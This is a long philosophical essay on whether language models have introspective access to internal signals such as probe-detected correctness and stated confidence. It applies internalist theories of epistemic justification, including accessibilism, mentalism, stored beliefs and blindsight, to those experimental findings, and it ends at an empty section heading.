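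If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 30% of its errors, which is a gain of 30%. The team compared each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the Qwen family, the gain was 34.2% with the model's own explanations and 31.2% with the other model's.

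Another model's explanations therefore provided most of the same value. The control is also weaker than Karvonen and colleagues', because the other model was only explaining its own answer and had not studied the first model's behaviour. A model that gives great weight to age when it diagnoses heart disease will probably cite age in its explanation, just as it might in a general discussion of the disease. Its explanation would then predict its judgements better than another model's would, even if it never examined how it reached this particular judgement.

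Differences in method do not fully explain the conflict. Belinda Li and colleagues used the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues but found a self-advantage in a narrower task. Their prompts contained a planted hint about the answer, and the model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. Binder and colleagues had found no advantage on a similar task with a different pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, access to its own state may help a model only after it has learned its general habits, which takes more data when the behaviours are varied.

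### Planted thoughts and a causal criterion

Comparing two models shows which predicts better, but not where a report comes from. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested the source directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by adding a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

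In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the activations before the word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and give a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's report depended partly on its earlier internal state.

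These experiments show that a model's report can depend on an internal state that the text does not reveal. But detection failed in four of every five trials, even under the best conditions. An injected vector is also an artificial disturbance, so detecting one does not show that a model can detect its ordinary uncertainty.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan propose a criterion that such experiments can test. A self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. A chatbot's account of how it drafted and revised a poem fails because the process it describes never happened. Their minimal example of success is a model that correctly infers its own temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens)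 from text it has just written.

Song, Lederman and colleagues objected in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that anyone could make the same inference by reading the text. When they asked models for a "crazy" sentence, the models tended to report a high temperature regardless of the actual setting. Under the paper's proposed definition, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

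Whether stated confidence counts as a report of the internal signal depends on the criterion. Gemma's confidence ratings change when researchers alter its stored assessment of an answer, and Llama's change when they alter its uncertainty over the options, so both meet the causal half of Comsa and Shanahan's test. They meet the other half only if "90%" is a report of how settled the answer is, because it is often inaccurate as a report of how likely the answer is to be right. Neither experiment compared the model with an outsider, so it is unknown whether either model would meet the stricter test.

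Fine-tuning can make stated confidence more informative, sometimes as informative as a probe. The evidence is mixed on whether it does this by making those reports draw on the model's own internal state, and it is stronger for uncertainty between answers than for correctness. A direct test would apply the two-model control to *Making LLMs Say What They Know* by training both Llama and Qwen to state the scores of a probe on Qwen, then comparing the scores they state on questions that only one of them answers correctly.

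## What internalists about justification mean by access

Whether a language model has access to one of its internal signals depends on what "access" means. Philosophers have long debated what it means for people, in their work on epistemic justification, the kind of support a true belief must have enough of to count as knowledge. A lucky guess may be true, but the guesser has no justification for believing it.

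Externalists reject the internalist claim that only factors internal to a believer can justify a belief. The best-known externalists are reliabilists, who think a belief is justified if it was formed by a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer is unaware of this.

### Accessibilism and mentalism

*Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee, 2001) distinguishes two views that philosophers had been calling internalism. Accessibilism requires the believer to have access to whatever justifies a belief, while mentalism requires only that whatever justifies the belief be part of the believer's mental life.

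Feldman and Conee defend mentalism, which they state as two theses. In plainer words than theirs:

- S: A person's mental states, events and conditions settle how far each of the person's beliefs is justified.
- M: If two possible people are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for both of them, to the same extent.

Mental states here include dispositions, such as a belief someone keeps while asleep. A reliabilist rejects M because two people could be mental duplicates while only one of them forms beliefs by a reliable process.

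The argument for mentalism rests on pairs of examples. Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby and read a forecast of very warm weather. Bob then steps outside and feels the heat. His belief that the day is warm is now better justified than Ray's, although the temperature outside is the same for both men and only Bob's mind has changed. In another example, Hilary is a brain in a vat, fed false experiences, who believes that he ate oatmeal yesterday. His belief is false, but it is well justified if the memory seems vivid and ordinary, and poorly justified if it seems faint and odd.

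Feldman and Conee conclude that whatever improves a belief's justification either brings an outside fact into the mind or is a purely mental change. They admit that examples cannot prove this, and one pair of mental duplicates who differed in justification would refute it. Bob's case also does little to decide between mentalism and accessibilism, because his feeling of heat is both mental and easy for him to notice.

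Mentalism, unlike accessibilism, allows justification to depend on mental states that a person cannot become aware of. Under M, justification can differ only where mental states differ, but M does not specify which mental states matter.

### Having a justification and using it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* also distinguishes propositional from doxastic justification. In its example, Alice's evidence supports the view that housing prices will rise, but she has not thought about the matter and has no belief about it. She has propositional justification, meaning she has good enough grounds to believe that prices will rise. If she comes to believe it on those grounds, her belief is also doxastically justified. If she believes it because of a horoscope, she has only propositional justification.

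Doxastic justification requires that a belief be based on the grounds that support it, and many philosophers think that basing involves a causal link. A person may be unable to tell by reflection which of several grounds caused a belief. Partly for this reason, internalists usually present their view as about propositional justification.

### Access to grounds, or also to what they support

Accessibilists disagree about what a person must have access to for a belief to be justified. Toribio, in *Accessibility, implicit bias, and epistemic justification*, gives the example of believing that Clara is wearing a black shirt. Weak accessibilism requires access only to the ground for this belief, the experience of seeing Clara in the shirt. Strong accessibilism also requires the believer to be aware that the experience justifies the belief.

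William Alston argued that the usual case for internalism leads to the strong version. If people have a duty to regulate their beliefs by their grounds, they cannot fulfil that duty without knowing which grounds support which beliefs. Few people could meet that requirement, which Alston took as a reason to reject the case.

Feldman and Conee reply that justification need not involve duties, and that having the right evidence can be enough. They accept that some beliefs also need information linking them to the evidence. A logic teaching assistant can see that one sentence follows from another, while a beginner cannot, so only the assistant is justified in accepting the conclusion. But the assistant's extra information is about logic, and she doesn't need a theory of what justifies what.

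In contrast, Smithies, in *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind*, defends access to justification itself. If Jp means that a person has justification to believe p, the principle is

Jp ↔ JJp

A person has justification to believe something exactly when they have justification to believe that they have this justification. This condition concerns propositional justification, so a child can have justified beliefs without forming any beliefs about justification.

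Smithies argues that denying the principle leads to absurdity. Suppose someone has justification to believe that it is raining, but lacks justification to believe that they have this justification. They must then have justification either to deny that they have it or to suspend judgement about whether they do. So they would have justification to believe "It is raining, but I have no justification for believing so", or "It is raining, but it is an open question whether I have justification for believing so". Neither is reasonable to believe, so the supposition must be false. A similar argument covers the other direction of the principle.

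One objection is that joining justified beliefs does not always preserve their justification. An author may be justified in believing each sentence of a book, but not in believing that the whole book is free of errors. Smithies answers that believing both halves of the rain sentence is already irrational, even if the person never joins them. An externalist can deny this, since a person may have good evidence about the weather and misleading evidence about how good that evidence is.

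### Awareness now or on reflection

Internalists also disagree about what kind of access counts. The strictest include only what a person is conscious of at the moment. Most also include what the person could bring to mind by reflection, which usually means introspection, memory and reasoning, without new observation.

Alvin Goldman raised the problem of stored beliefs against the strict view. At any given time, almost everything a person knows is outside their conscious thoughts. Someone listening to a lecture still knows that Washington is the capital of the United States, but nothing in their present experience supports that belief.

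Feldman and Conee offer two explanations of how stored beliefs can be justified. The first is that only conscious beliefs are justified in the most basic sense, while stored beliefs are justified "dispositionally", because the person has stored reasons for them. The second is that stored memories are themselves evidence, so they can justify beliefs without becoming conscious.

Goldman objects that a disposition to have evidence is not enough for justification. A train passenger who has just woken up could see the landscape by opening his eyes, but until he does, he has no justification for beliefs about it. Feldman and Conee agree about the passenger but reply that a memory is evidence a person already has, whereas the passenger only has the ability to acquire evidence.

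Feldman has also defended the strict view on his own, with an example that Smithies discusses. A friend assures a hiker that he can manage the climb to Precarious Peak. In one version, the hiker has a memory that this friend overestimates his abilities, but he does not call it to mind. In the other, a guidebook in his pocket describes the route as suitable only for experts. Feldman holds that in both versions the hiker's belief fits the evidence he has at that moment, though he should have gathered more by searching his memory or opening the book.

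Smithies thinks this excludes too much from the mind, because background beliefs justify a great deal even when we aren't thinking of them, but does not extend the mind to include the guidebook. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue for extending it further. They imagine two people going to the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook plays the role of memory, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

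Smithies replies that Inga reaches her information by introspection and Otto reaches his by perception. If Otto misreads the notebook because of a visual illusion, he has made no error of reasoning. But if Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and concludes that she has no such belief, she is irrational. Clark and Chalmers stipulate that both are equally reliable, so the difference is in how they gain access to the information.

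### Forgotten evidence

Memory also provides the strongest candidate for a pair of mental duplicates who differ in justification. In another of Goldman's examples, Sally read in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy. She has forgotten where she learned it, but her belief still seems justified. In a second version, she read it in a disreputable tabloid and has also forgotten the source. The two Sallys now have the same beliefs, memories and feelings. If, as Goldman thinks, only the newspaper reader's belief is justified, then M is false.

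Feldman and Conee accept that the tabloid reader does not know that broccoli is healthy, but they argue that her belief is justified. She reasonably thinks she gets such beliefs from good sources, but she is right about broccoli only by luck. Philosophers call a justified belief that is true only by luck a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, and do not count it as knowledge.

Oddly, this means that forgetting can make a belief better justified. Feldman and Conee explain this with defeaters, which are reasons that cancel a justification the person would otherwise have. Sally's memory of the tabloid defeats her justification. Once she forgets the tabloid, the general trustworthiness of her memory supports the belief, and no defeater cancels that support.

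They also ask what Sally should do if she learned about broccoli from the tabloid and about peas from the newspaper, and has forgotten both sources. It would be unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other. This argument is persuasive about what she can reasonably do now, but it is less clear that justification concerns only that.

Barnett (2022), in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, argues that the common motives for internalism are compatible with counting dispositional and even past mental states as internal. An internalist who did this could say that the two Sallys differ in justification because they have different mental histories. The cause of the difference would still be inside the mind, but the internalist would have to give up the idea that a person must be able to access it now.

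Defeaters can also be stored but hard to bring to mind. Feldman and Conee imagine someone whose many stored beliefs together imply that a conscious belief is false, though the combination is too complex for the person to think through. They leave open whether the combination defeats the belief. Mentalists can say that every stored belief counts, or only those whose relevance the person could readily notice. An accessibilist who requires awareness of the whole combination has to say that it does not defeat the belief.

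### Grounds the believer cannot name

The standard case for requiring access is Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, a clairvoyant. Norman has a completely reliable power to sense certain facts at a distance, but no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but he has no evidence for or against it. BonJour judges that the belief is not justified, because nothing supports it from Norman's point of view.

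Amia Srinivasan gives an example that counts against requiring access for justification. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's house. The friend's father is polite and generous, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist towards Arabs. Thinking back over the evening, she cannot find anything he did that would support this, and she would say that she "just knows". He is in fact racist, and she has subconsciously picked up subtle cues in his behaviour. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified.

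Nour and Norman are both reliable, and neither can point to a ground for their belief. If they deserve different verdicts, one possible reason is that Nour's mind has registered evidence about her host, while Norman's belief comes from an unexplained power. A mentalist could appeal to that difference if registering the cues is a mental state of the right kind, but an accessibilist cannot, because Nour has no access to the cues. The reader's judgement may also depend partly on information that the story provides but Nour lacks, namely that her host is racist and that her reaction tracked real cues.

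Some philosophers draw a different lesson from chicken-sexers, who can reliably sort male chicks from female ones without any idea how they do it, presumably by responding to features they cannot consciously identify. These philosophers conclude that chicken-sexers know which chicks are male although their beliefs are not justified or rational. On that view, knowledge does not require justification, so accessibilists can grant that Nour has knowledge while denying that her belief is justified.

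Nour and the chicken-sexer do have access to a feeling of conviction. Alvin Plantinga considered whether such feelings could be evidence. People do not seem to believe that 2 + 1 = 3 on the basis of sensations or other beliefs. Plantinga suggests that the proposition has a "felt attractiveness", while 2 + 1 = 5 feels absurd. But he argues that if this feeling justifies the belief, then every belief is justified, because no one can believe something that does not seem true.

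Feldman and Conee deny that every belief comes with such a feeling. People accept some conclusions reluctantly, because the reasons support them, and hold other beliefs out of fear. They add that a little evidence does not amount to justification, since other evidence can outweigh it. People also have other support for simple arithmetic, including years of using it without correction.

On this reply, conviction could still count as one piece of evidence. Smithies objects that conviction itself needs justification, because a person can feel too certain. Nour's strong feeling would then help her only if she had some reason to trust it, such as a record of being right about people, and the story gives her no such reason.

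In another of Feldman and Conee's examples, an expert bird-watcher and a novice get the same clear view of a woodpecker, but only the expert is justified in believing that it is one. They attribute this difference to what the expert has learned about how woodpeckers look. She need not consciously think of that information, but unlike the chicken-sexer, she could probably recall some of it, such as the shape of the bill. Internalists who count only conscious states must appeal instead to her sense of familiarity. Smithies replies that a novice who jumped to the right conclusion could feel just as sure, so the feeling cannot explain why only the expert is justified.

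### Implicit bias

Some states that a person cannot access make a belief less justified. In *Accessibilism and the Challenge from Implicit Bias*, Puddifoot (2016) argues that accessibilists cannot explain the difference between a belief produced by implicit bias and one produced by an unbiased response to the same evidence.

As Toribio describes the main case, Jones is a juror in the trial of a black man for rape. In one version, he weighs the evidence, finds it convincing and believes that the defendant is guilty. In the other, the evidence is the same, but he finds it convincing only because he unconsciously associates black men with violence. Puddifoot judges that Jones's belief in the second version is unjustified, or at least less justified. If Jones has no access to his bias, then something he cannot access has affected how justified his belief is.

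Accessibilists can reply by distinguishing propositional from doxastic justification. Both jurors have the same evidence, so both have the same grounds for believing that the defendant is guilty. The biased juror goes wrong in how he arrives at the belief, which accessibilism does not address. Toribio accepts this point but thinks a revised case could still challenge accessibilism, because the biased juror seems to have failed in a duty he could meet only with awareness he lacks.

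Toribio also questions whether implicit biases are inaccessible. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues distinguish between awareness of an attitude's source, its content and its impact on other thoughts and behaviour. They reviewed the evidence and found that people are often aware of the content of their biases but not of their source. In one experiment, participants who thought that researchers could detect false answers reported attitudes closer to those that indirect tests revealed. So Jones might be able to report an association between black men and violence without noticing that it has shaped his reading of the evidence.

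Accessibilists might use this awareness of content to meet the challenge, but Toribio concludes that the available ways to do this require believers to be implausibly reflective.

### States that shape beliefs without being beliefs

Some internal states carry information and help to produce beliefs, but do not seem to be beliefs themselves. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called these subdoxastic states and gave three examples:

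- A speaker can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, using stored information about grammar that the speaker cannot state.
- A viewer sees two patterns of random dots, one with each eye. A section of one pattern is shifted sideways, and that section appears to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system has measured the shift, but the viewer is aware only of the apparent depth.
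- Men judged a woman more attractive in a photograph in which her pupils had been enlarged. They could not say why, and generally could not identify any difference from the original photograph.

Stich argues that beliefs have two features that these states lack. People can normally become conscious of what they believe and report it, and they can combine a belief with almost any other belief to reach new conclusions. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain grammatical rule holds, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believes that the rule holds, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If the rule is merely stored in the system that processes her speech, she will not draw that conclusion.

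Two cases complicate what counts as access. Stich is willing to call a repressed belief of the kind psychoanalysts describe a belief, even though it is also unavailable to consciousness, if some mechanism is blocking the normal route to awareness. And some of the men might have noticed the enlarged pupils if someone had asked about them. Stich prefers to explain this by saying that the question would start the formation of a new belief, perhaps drawing on the subdoxastic state, whereas a question about a person's mother's maiden name brings out a belief the person already had.

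Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onward, that inference operates on beliefs, and that the early states in this process are therefore beliefs. Stich agrees that perception may involve inference but concludes that inference can also operate on states that are not beliefs. The disagreement is partly about words, but Stich's distinction between beliefs and these other states marks a real difference in what a person can do with the information.

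Declan Smithies (2019), in a post also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, accepts the boundary between the two but argues that it depends on conscious access alone. He starts from a difference in rationality. Someone with two contradictory beliefs is irrational, but someone who disbelieves a rule of grammar that their language system stores is not. Smithies tests his explanation of this difference on two imagined people. The first is disposed to judge that the rule holds and believes that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken, but does not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. This person seems irrational, so the state is a belief even though it is isolated from the person's other beliefs. The second concludes that Chomsky is mistaken without being disposed to judge that the rule holds. This person also seems irrational, so a state can be widely connected to other beliefs without being a belief.

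The verdict on the second person is open to doubt. Berger's *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role* cites an experiment in which people were shown a simple logical argument, with one premise hidden from awareness by a visual mask. They identified the conclusion faster than people who had seen an invalid argument. If the hidden premise contributed through inference, a mind can reason from something it cannot consciously judge, though reaction times cannot settle whether doing so is rational.

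### Access consciousness and blindsight

Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) distinguishes two meanings of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain. It is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. The definition quoted in Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* requires the content to be "poised" for all three uses. A fact learned years ago and not yet recalled may be retrievable without being poised in this sense.

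The distinction matters most in discussions of blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When they have to guess whether an X or an O is there, many are right far more often than chance. Block (1996) points out that what they detect there is unconscious in both senses, since they neither experience it nor use it freely in reasoning and action.

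To find out which kind of consciousness justifies beliefs, philosophers imagine super-blindsight, in which a person spontaneously forms accurate beliefs about the blind area but still has no visual experience of it. Smithies (2019), in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, argues that unconscious visual information justifies nothing in either condition. The argument has three steps:

1. People with blindsight do not form beliefs about the blind area until they learn how accurate their guesses are.
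2. This caution is entirely reasonable, because their problem is with vision and not with reasoning.
3. If the unconscious information justified a belief, withholding that belief would be less than fully reasonable.

The information therefore does not justify the belief. Smithies adds that this would be true even if the belief were spontaneous, because being disposed to believe something does not make it reasonable to believe. The argument rests on a view that Smithies (2012) calls phenomenal mentalism in *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*. On this view, differences in justification depend on the phenomenal character of mental states. Stored beliefs can still contribute to justification because they dispose a person to make conscious judgements.

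People with blindsight can gain justified beliefs in another way. Once they know their guesses have usually been right, they can infer from their inclination to guess X that there is probably an X. Smithies holds that the justification then comes from noticing the inclination and knowing the record of past guesses, not from the unconscious perception.

Berger rejects the argument, starting from the case of a patient known as TN, who reported seeing nothing but avoided the obstacles in a corridor as he walked down it. Berger argues that TN's unconscious perception gave him evidence about the obstacles and led to unconscious beliefs about them. TN's behaviour shows that he used the information, but it is weaker support for the claim that he had beliefs, because some perceptual states might guide movement directly. Berger answers that TN moved slowly and deliberately, which suggests that beliefs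 were involved.

Berger offers two ways to resist Smithies's conclusion. The first is to say that people with blindsight fall short of ideal rationality but should not be blamed for failing to use evidence they are unaware of. The second is to apply the rules of rationality separately to conscious and unconscious states. TN's unconscious beliefs would then fit his unconscious evidence, and he would be right to withhold a conscious belief. This preserves the judgement that TN is reasonable, but it also means that unconscious evidence does not bear on what he should consciously believe or say.

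### Justification without access

A reliabilist can avoid most of these disputes by denying that justification requires access. On this view, if Nour's way of detecting racism usually gives true beliefs, her belief is justified whether or not she can find the cues, and the same goes for beliefs formed through super-blindsight.

Internalists object that justification should guide people in deciding what to believe, and a factor cannot guide people who are unable to detect it. Externalists reply that people can break a rule without being able to tell that they have. Someone who acts in self-defence against a threat that only seems real may be excused but not justified, and a careful believer who relies on a faulty process may be in a similar position.

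A second objection, the new evil demon problem, concerns people who have the same experiences as everyone else but whom a demon systematically deceives. Their perception is completely unreliable, yet their beliefs seem as reasonable as anyone's. Goldman suggested judging a process by how well it would work in normal surroundings, meaning those that fit people's general beliefs about the world. The victims' beliefs could then count as justified without a requirement of access, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reliabilists disagree about whether to revise their theory this way.

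Some reliabilists, including Goldman, have said that they are not offering a theory of rational belief. If so, reliabilists and internalists may partly be evaluating different things, with reliabilists assessing how well a belief-forming process tracks the truth and internalists assessing how sensible a belief is from the thinker's own point of view. Stewart Cohen objects that "justified" and "rational" are virtually synonyms.

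### Tests for any thinker

Each internalist view gives a test for whether information counts as the thinker's own evidence. The table applies these tests to Inga's stored memory of the museum's address and to the cues Nour picked up at dinner.

| Test | Requirement | Inga's memory | Nour's cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | A mental state of the thinker carries the information | Yes | Probably |
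| Present awareness | The thinker is conscious of the information now | No | No |
| Reflection | The thinker could become conscious of it by introspection, memory and reasoning, with no new observation | Yes | No |
| Reflection on support | By the same means, the thinker could also tell what it supports | Usually | No |
| General use | The thinker could combine it with almost any other belief to draw new conclusions | Yes | No |
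| Poise | It is ready to guide reasoning, action and speech | Once she recalls it | No |
| Judgement | On considering the matter, the thinker would judge that it is so, and the judgement would express the stored state | Yes | No |

The mental-state test is the most permissive, but passing it is not enough for justification, because mentalists still have to decide which mental states count. Stich holds that general use and access to consciousness normally occur together, while Smithies relies on judgement alone. Reliabilists do not require access, and judge a belief only by how often beliefs formed in the same way are true.

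The tests apply to reasons for doubt as well as reasons for belief. Until Sally forgets the tabloid, her memory of it passes the reflection test and defeats her justification. Passing a test shows only that a thinker has a reason. Whether a belief is based on that reason depends on what produced the belief.

Applying a test of access also requires saying exactly which information is meant. Nour is aware of her conviction but not of the cues behind it, so only the conviction passes the test of present awareness. A thinker's answer to a question doesn't settle whether the thinker already had access to the information, because the question may have led to a new belief, as Stich suggests it would for the men looking at photographs. If a friend watched a recording of the dinner and told Nour what her host had done, Nour would gain a new reason for her belief without ever having had access to the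 cues.

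## Does unreported information count as access?

Internalists count a thinker's mental states as its reasons. The information behind the probe's 30% can therefore give the model a reason to doubt "Sydney" only if it belongs to one of the model's mental states. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that things can carry information without knowing anything, as a dictionary does about the world and tracks in the snow do about the local wildlife. A successful probe establishes that a model's activations carry information about whether its answer is right, but this alone doesn't establish that the information belongs to a mental state.

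### What would make a signal a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like:

- Accuracy: what a researcher decodes from the state is mostly true, on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent with one another, and rewording a sentence does not change them.
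- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as a thinker relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

All four criteria come in degrees. To illustrate the use criterion, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day. A researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that state. They also consider requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate, but reject this because reasonableness is much harder to test. A state can therefore meet all four criteria without being justified.

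Two signals from the experiments on confidence could be such a state. One is the correctness signal that probes detect, and the other is the confidence signal that changes a model's ratings when researchers steer or swap it. The table applies the criteria to these results, which Herrmann and Levinstein did not assess.

| Criterion | Correctness signal | Confidence signal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Often good within one task | Weak on hard questions |
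| Coherence | Poor where researchers have tested it | Unclear, since stated ratings vary with the format |
| Uniformity | Poor across different skills | Better, since one steering vector works on several subjects |
| Use | Not shown | Shown in Gemma and a few other models |

Coherence is a problem even for probes that rank answers well. Gekhman and colleagues' probe gave very different scores to "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", two wordings of the same right answer. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the accuracy of an earlier kind of truth probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences to a set of common facts. They called the evidence against uniformity weak, but Orgad and colleagues have since strengthened it by reporting failed transfers between tasks.

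Neither signal meets all four criteria. The correctness signal is the more accurate, but the evidence of use concerns the confidence signal.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. On the theories they survey, whether a state can be wrong depends on the function that evolution, learning or a designer gave it. A direction in the activations that merely happens to correlate with right answers cannot misrepresent anything, even if the correlation is weaker on another task.

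One proposed test for misrepresentation is to check whether an internal state has the wrong value when the model makes a mistake, and whether correcting the state corrects the mistake. Gemma's stored assessment passes part of this test, since it usually favours the wrong answers that Gemma accepts, and changing it changes the rating. But those experiments did not establish what training had selected the assessment to do.

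Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally have no beliefs. A belief, unlike something imagined, is defective if it is false, but a base model's internal states only have to help it predict text. Training that rewards truthful answers may give those states the further function of being true. If so, probes could score equally well on a base model and its chatbot version but detect beliefs only in the chatbot.

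### Degrees of belief

The 30% would have to be a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute credences to models. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and they recognise that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

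Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. A probe's success doesn't show that the information it finds is part of a belief. In principle, the probe could be detecting desires whose strength happens to correlate with the truth.

Keeling and Street also doubt the three usual ways of measuring credences. Stated confidence comes from a random draw, so the model might have given a different figure. This is a modest problem, since people with a settled credence also vary a little in the figures they give, and averaging over repeated trials can reduce the variation. Agreement among samples depends on the user's settings for randomness. Neutral settings remove that distortion, but Keeling and Street see no established reason why the frequency of answers should match a credence. Token probabilities apply to particular words, whereas credences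 apply to propositions, which a model can affirm in many ways.

Hofweber and colleagues defend a formula that deals with the many ways of affirming a proposition p:

credence in p = probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

Assent covers "yes", "yeah" and every other way of agreeing when asked whether p. P(True) is a simple version of this measure. Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it because it leaves out replies such as "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies, since "I am quite sure" also comments on the speaker's own state. The more serious objection is that rewording the question changes the probabilities, so it is unclear which wording gives the model's credence.

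This definition bases a model's credence only on what the model would assent to. If a model would assent to "Sydney" with a probability of 0.95, its credence is 0.95, regardless of any probe reading. Hofweber and colleagues accept that the definition would fail for a model able to lie.

Theories of belief also disagree about how much a model's behaviour matters. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), nearly all the theories surveyed allow language agents to have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, however, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world but hold that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act. They leave open whether models have these dispositions.

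Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the behaviour of nine models directly, using 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each model gave 16 responses per case, including a stated probability and decisions such as whether to take a bet. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number from some of the responses, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest.

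For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and their stated probabilities summarized their other responses less well.

Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever best explains its behaviour. If a model answers "Sydney", states 95% and bets accordingly, then on this view it believes "Sydney" to about that degree, and an internal signal of 30% that predicts none of its behaviour is not part of its belief. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that capable models have few hidden beliefs that guide decisions without showing up in stated probabilities. But the study did not examine activations, so it could not have detected information that affects no decision. A model might also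 respond consistently by recomputing the same estimate each time, without any lasting state.

### Three kinds of unreported signal

If we assume that models can have mental states, then whether they have access to an unreported signal depends on how the signal affects what they do. The table applies the internalist tests to three cases that the philosophers who proposed the tests did not discuss.

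| Test | Only a researcher's probe decodes it | It drives abstention but not the report | The model reports it after a better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Doubtful | Plausible | Plausible |
| Present awareness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reflection | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, if the report draws on the signal |
| Reflection on support | No evidence | No evidence | Only if the model also treats it as a reason for doubt |
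| General use | No evidence | One use only | Not shown by the report alone |
| Poise | No | For action, but not for speech | Partly, once the question has been asked |
| Judgement | No | No | Yes, if the signal was there before the question |

The row for present awareness is the same throughout because none of these experiments provides evidence about whether models are conscious. Internalists who tie all justification to consciousness would have to settle that question before reaching any verdict.

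A signal that only a probe can decode has the weakest claim to count as access. Goldstein and Levinstein explain why with Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe on its activations identified the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have held only the list of moves, with the probe learning the rules of Othello from its training labels and computing the board from the moves. Researchers ruled this out by editing the activations and showing that the model then chose moves that fit the edited board.

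Without a test like that, a correctness probe is open to the same doubt. The model may have stored only that a name is unfamiliar, while the probe learned from the labels that answers about unfamiliar names are often wrong. A generous mentalist could still count the unfamiliarity as a mental state, but its content would be "this name is rare". The model would need a further belief about rare names to infer "this answer is probably wrong".

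A signal that makes a model abstain but does not affect its stated confidence resembles the unconscious vision of TN, the patient who avoided obstacles he said he could not see. Berger would count such a signal as unconscious evidence. Smithies would not, because a model that states 95% confidence when asked does not judge that its answer is doubtful. There is no clear example of this in language models. Gemma's confidence signal does not qualify because it affects ratings as well as abstention. The closest evidence comes from the Delegate Game, where most models' choices followed the uncertainty of their answers more closely than their ratings did.

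Abstaining can also be a kind of report. The reply "I don't know" gives the user information about the model's uncertainty, and it conflicts with a stated confidence of 95% on the same question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey requires an introspective model to recognise its internal state before putting it into words, and adds that models might have representations of their own states that they never express. Abstention could come from such a representation, or directly from low confidence without one, and counting abstentions can't show which.

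The reflection test rules out new observation, so when a model reports the signal after a better question, the wording of that question matters. "Take your time" adds no information about Australia, so a model that then doubts "Sydney" may have drawn on what it already had. If the question includes a hint, such as "Many people confuse the capital with the largest city," the doubt could come entirely from the hint. Stich's caution applies even to a neutral question, because the question might have led the model to form a new estimate.

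Training is a bigger change than a question because it alters the model's weights. Someone who can tell two wines apart after a tasting course may not have been able to before. Similarly, a trained model may pass the reflection test that its earlier version failed. The amount of training needed is some evidence about the earlier version. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' finding that models need much less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. This would make sense if training connected models to information they already had.

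### The argument for access

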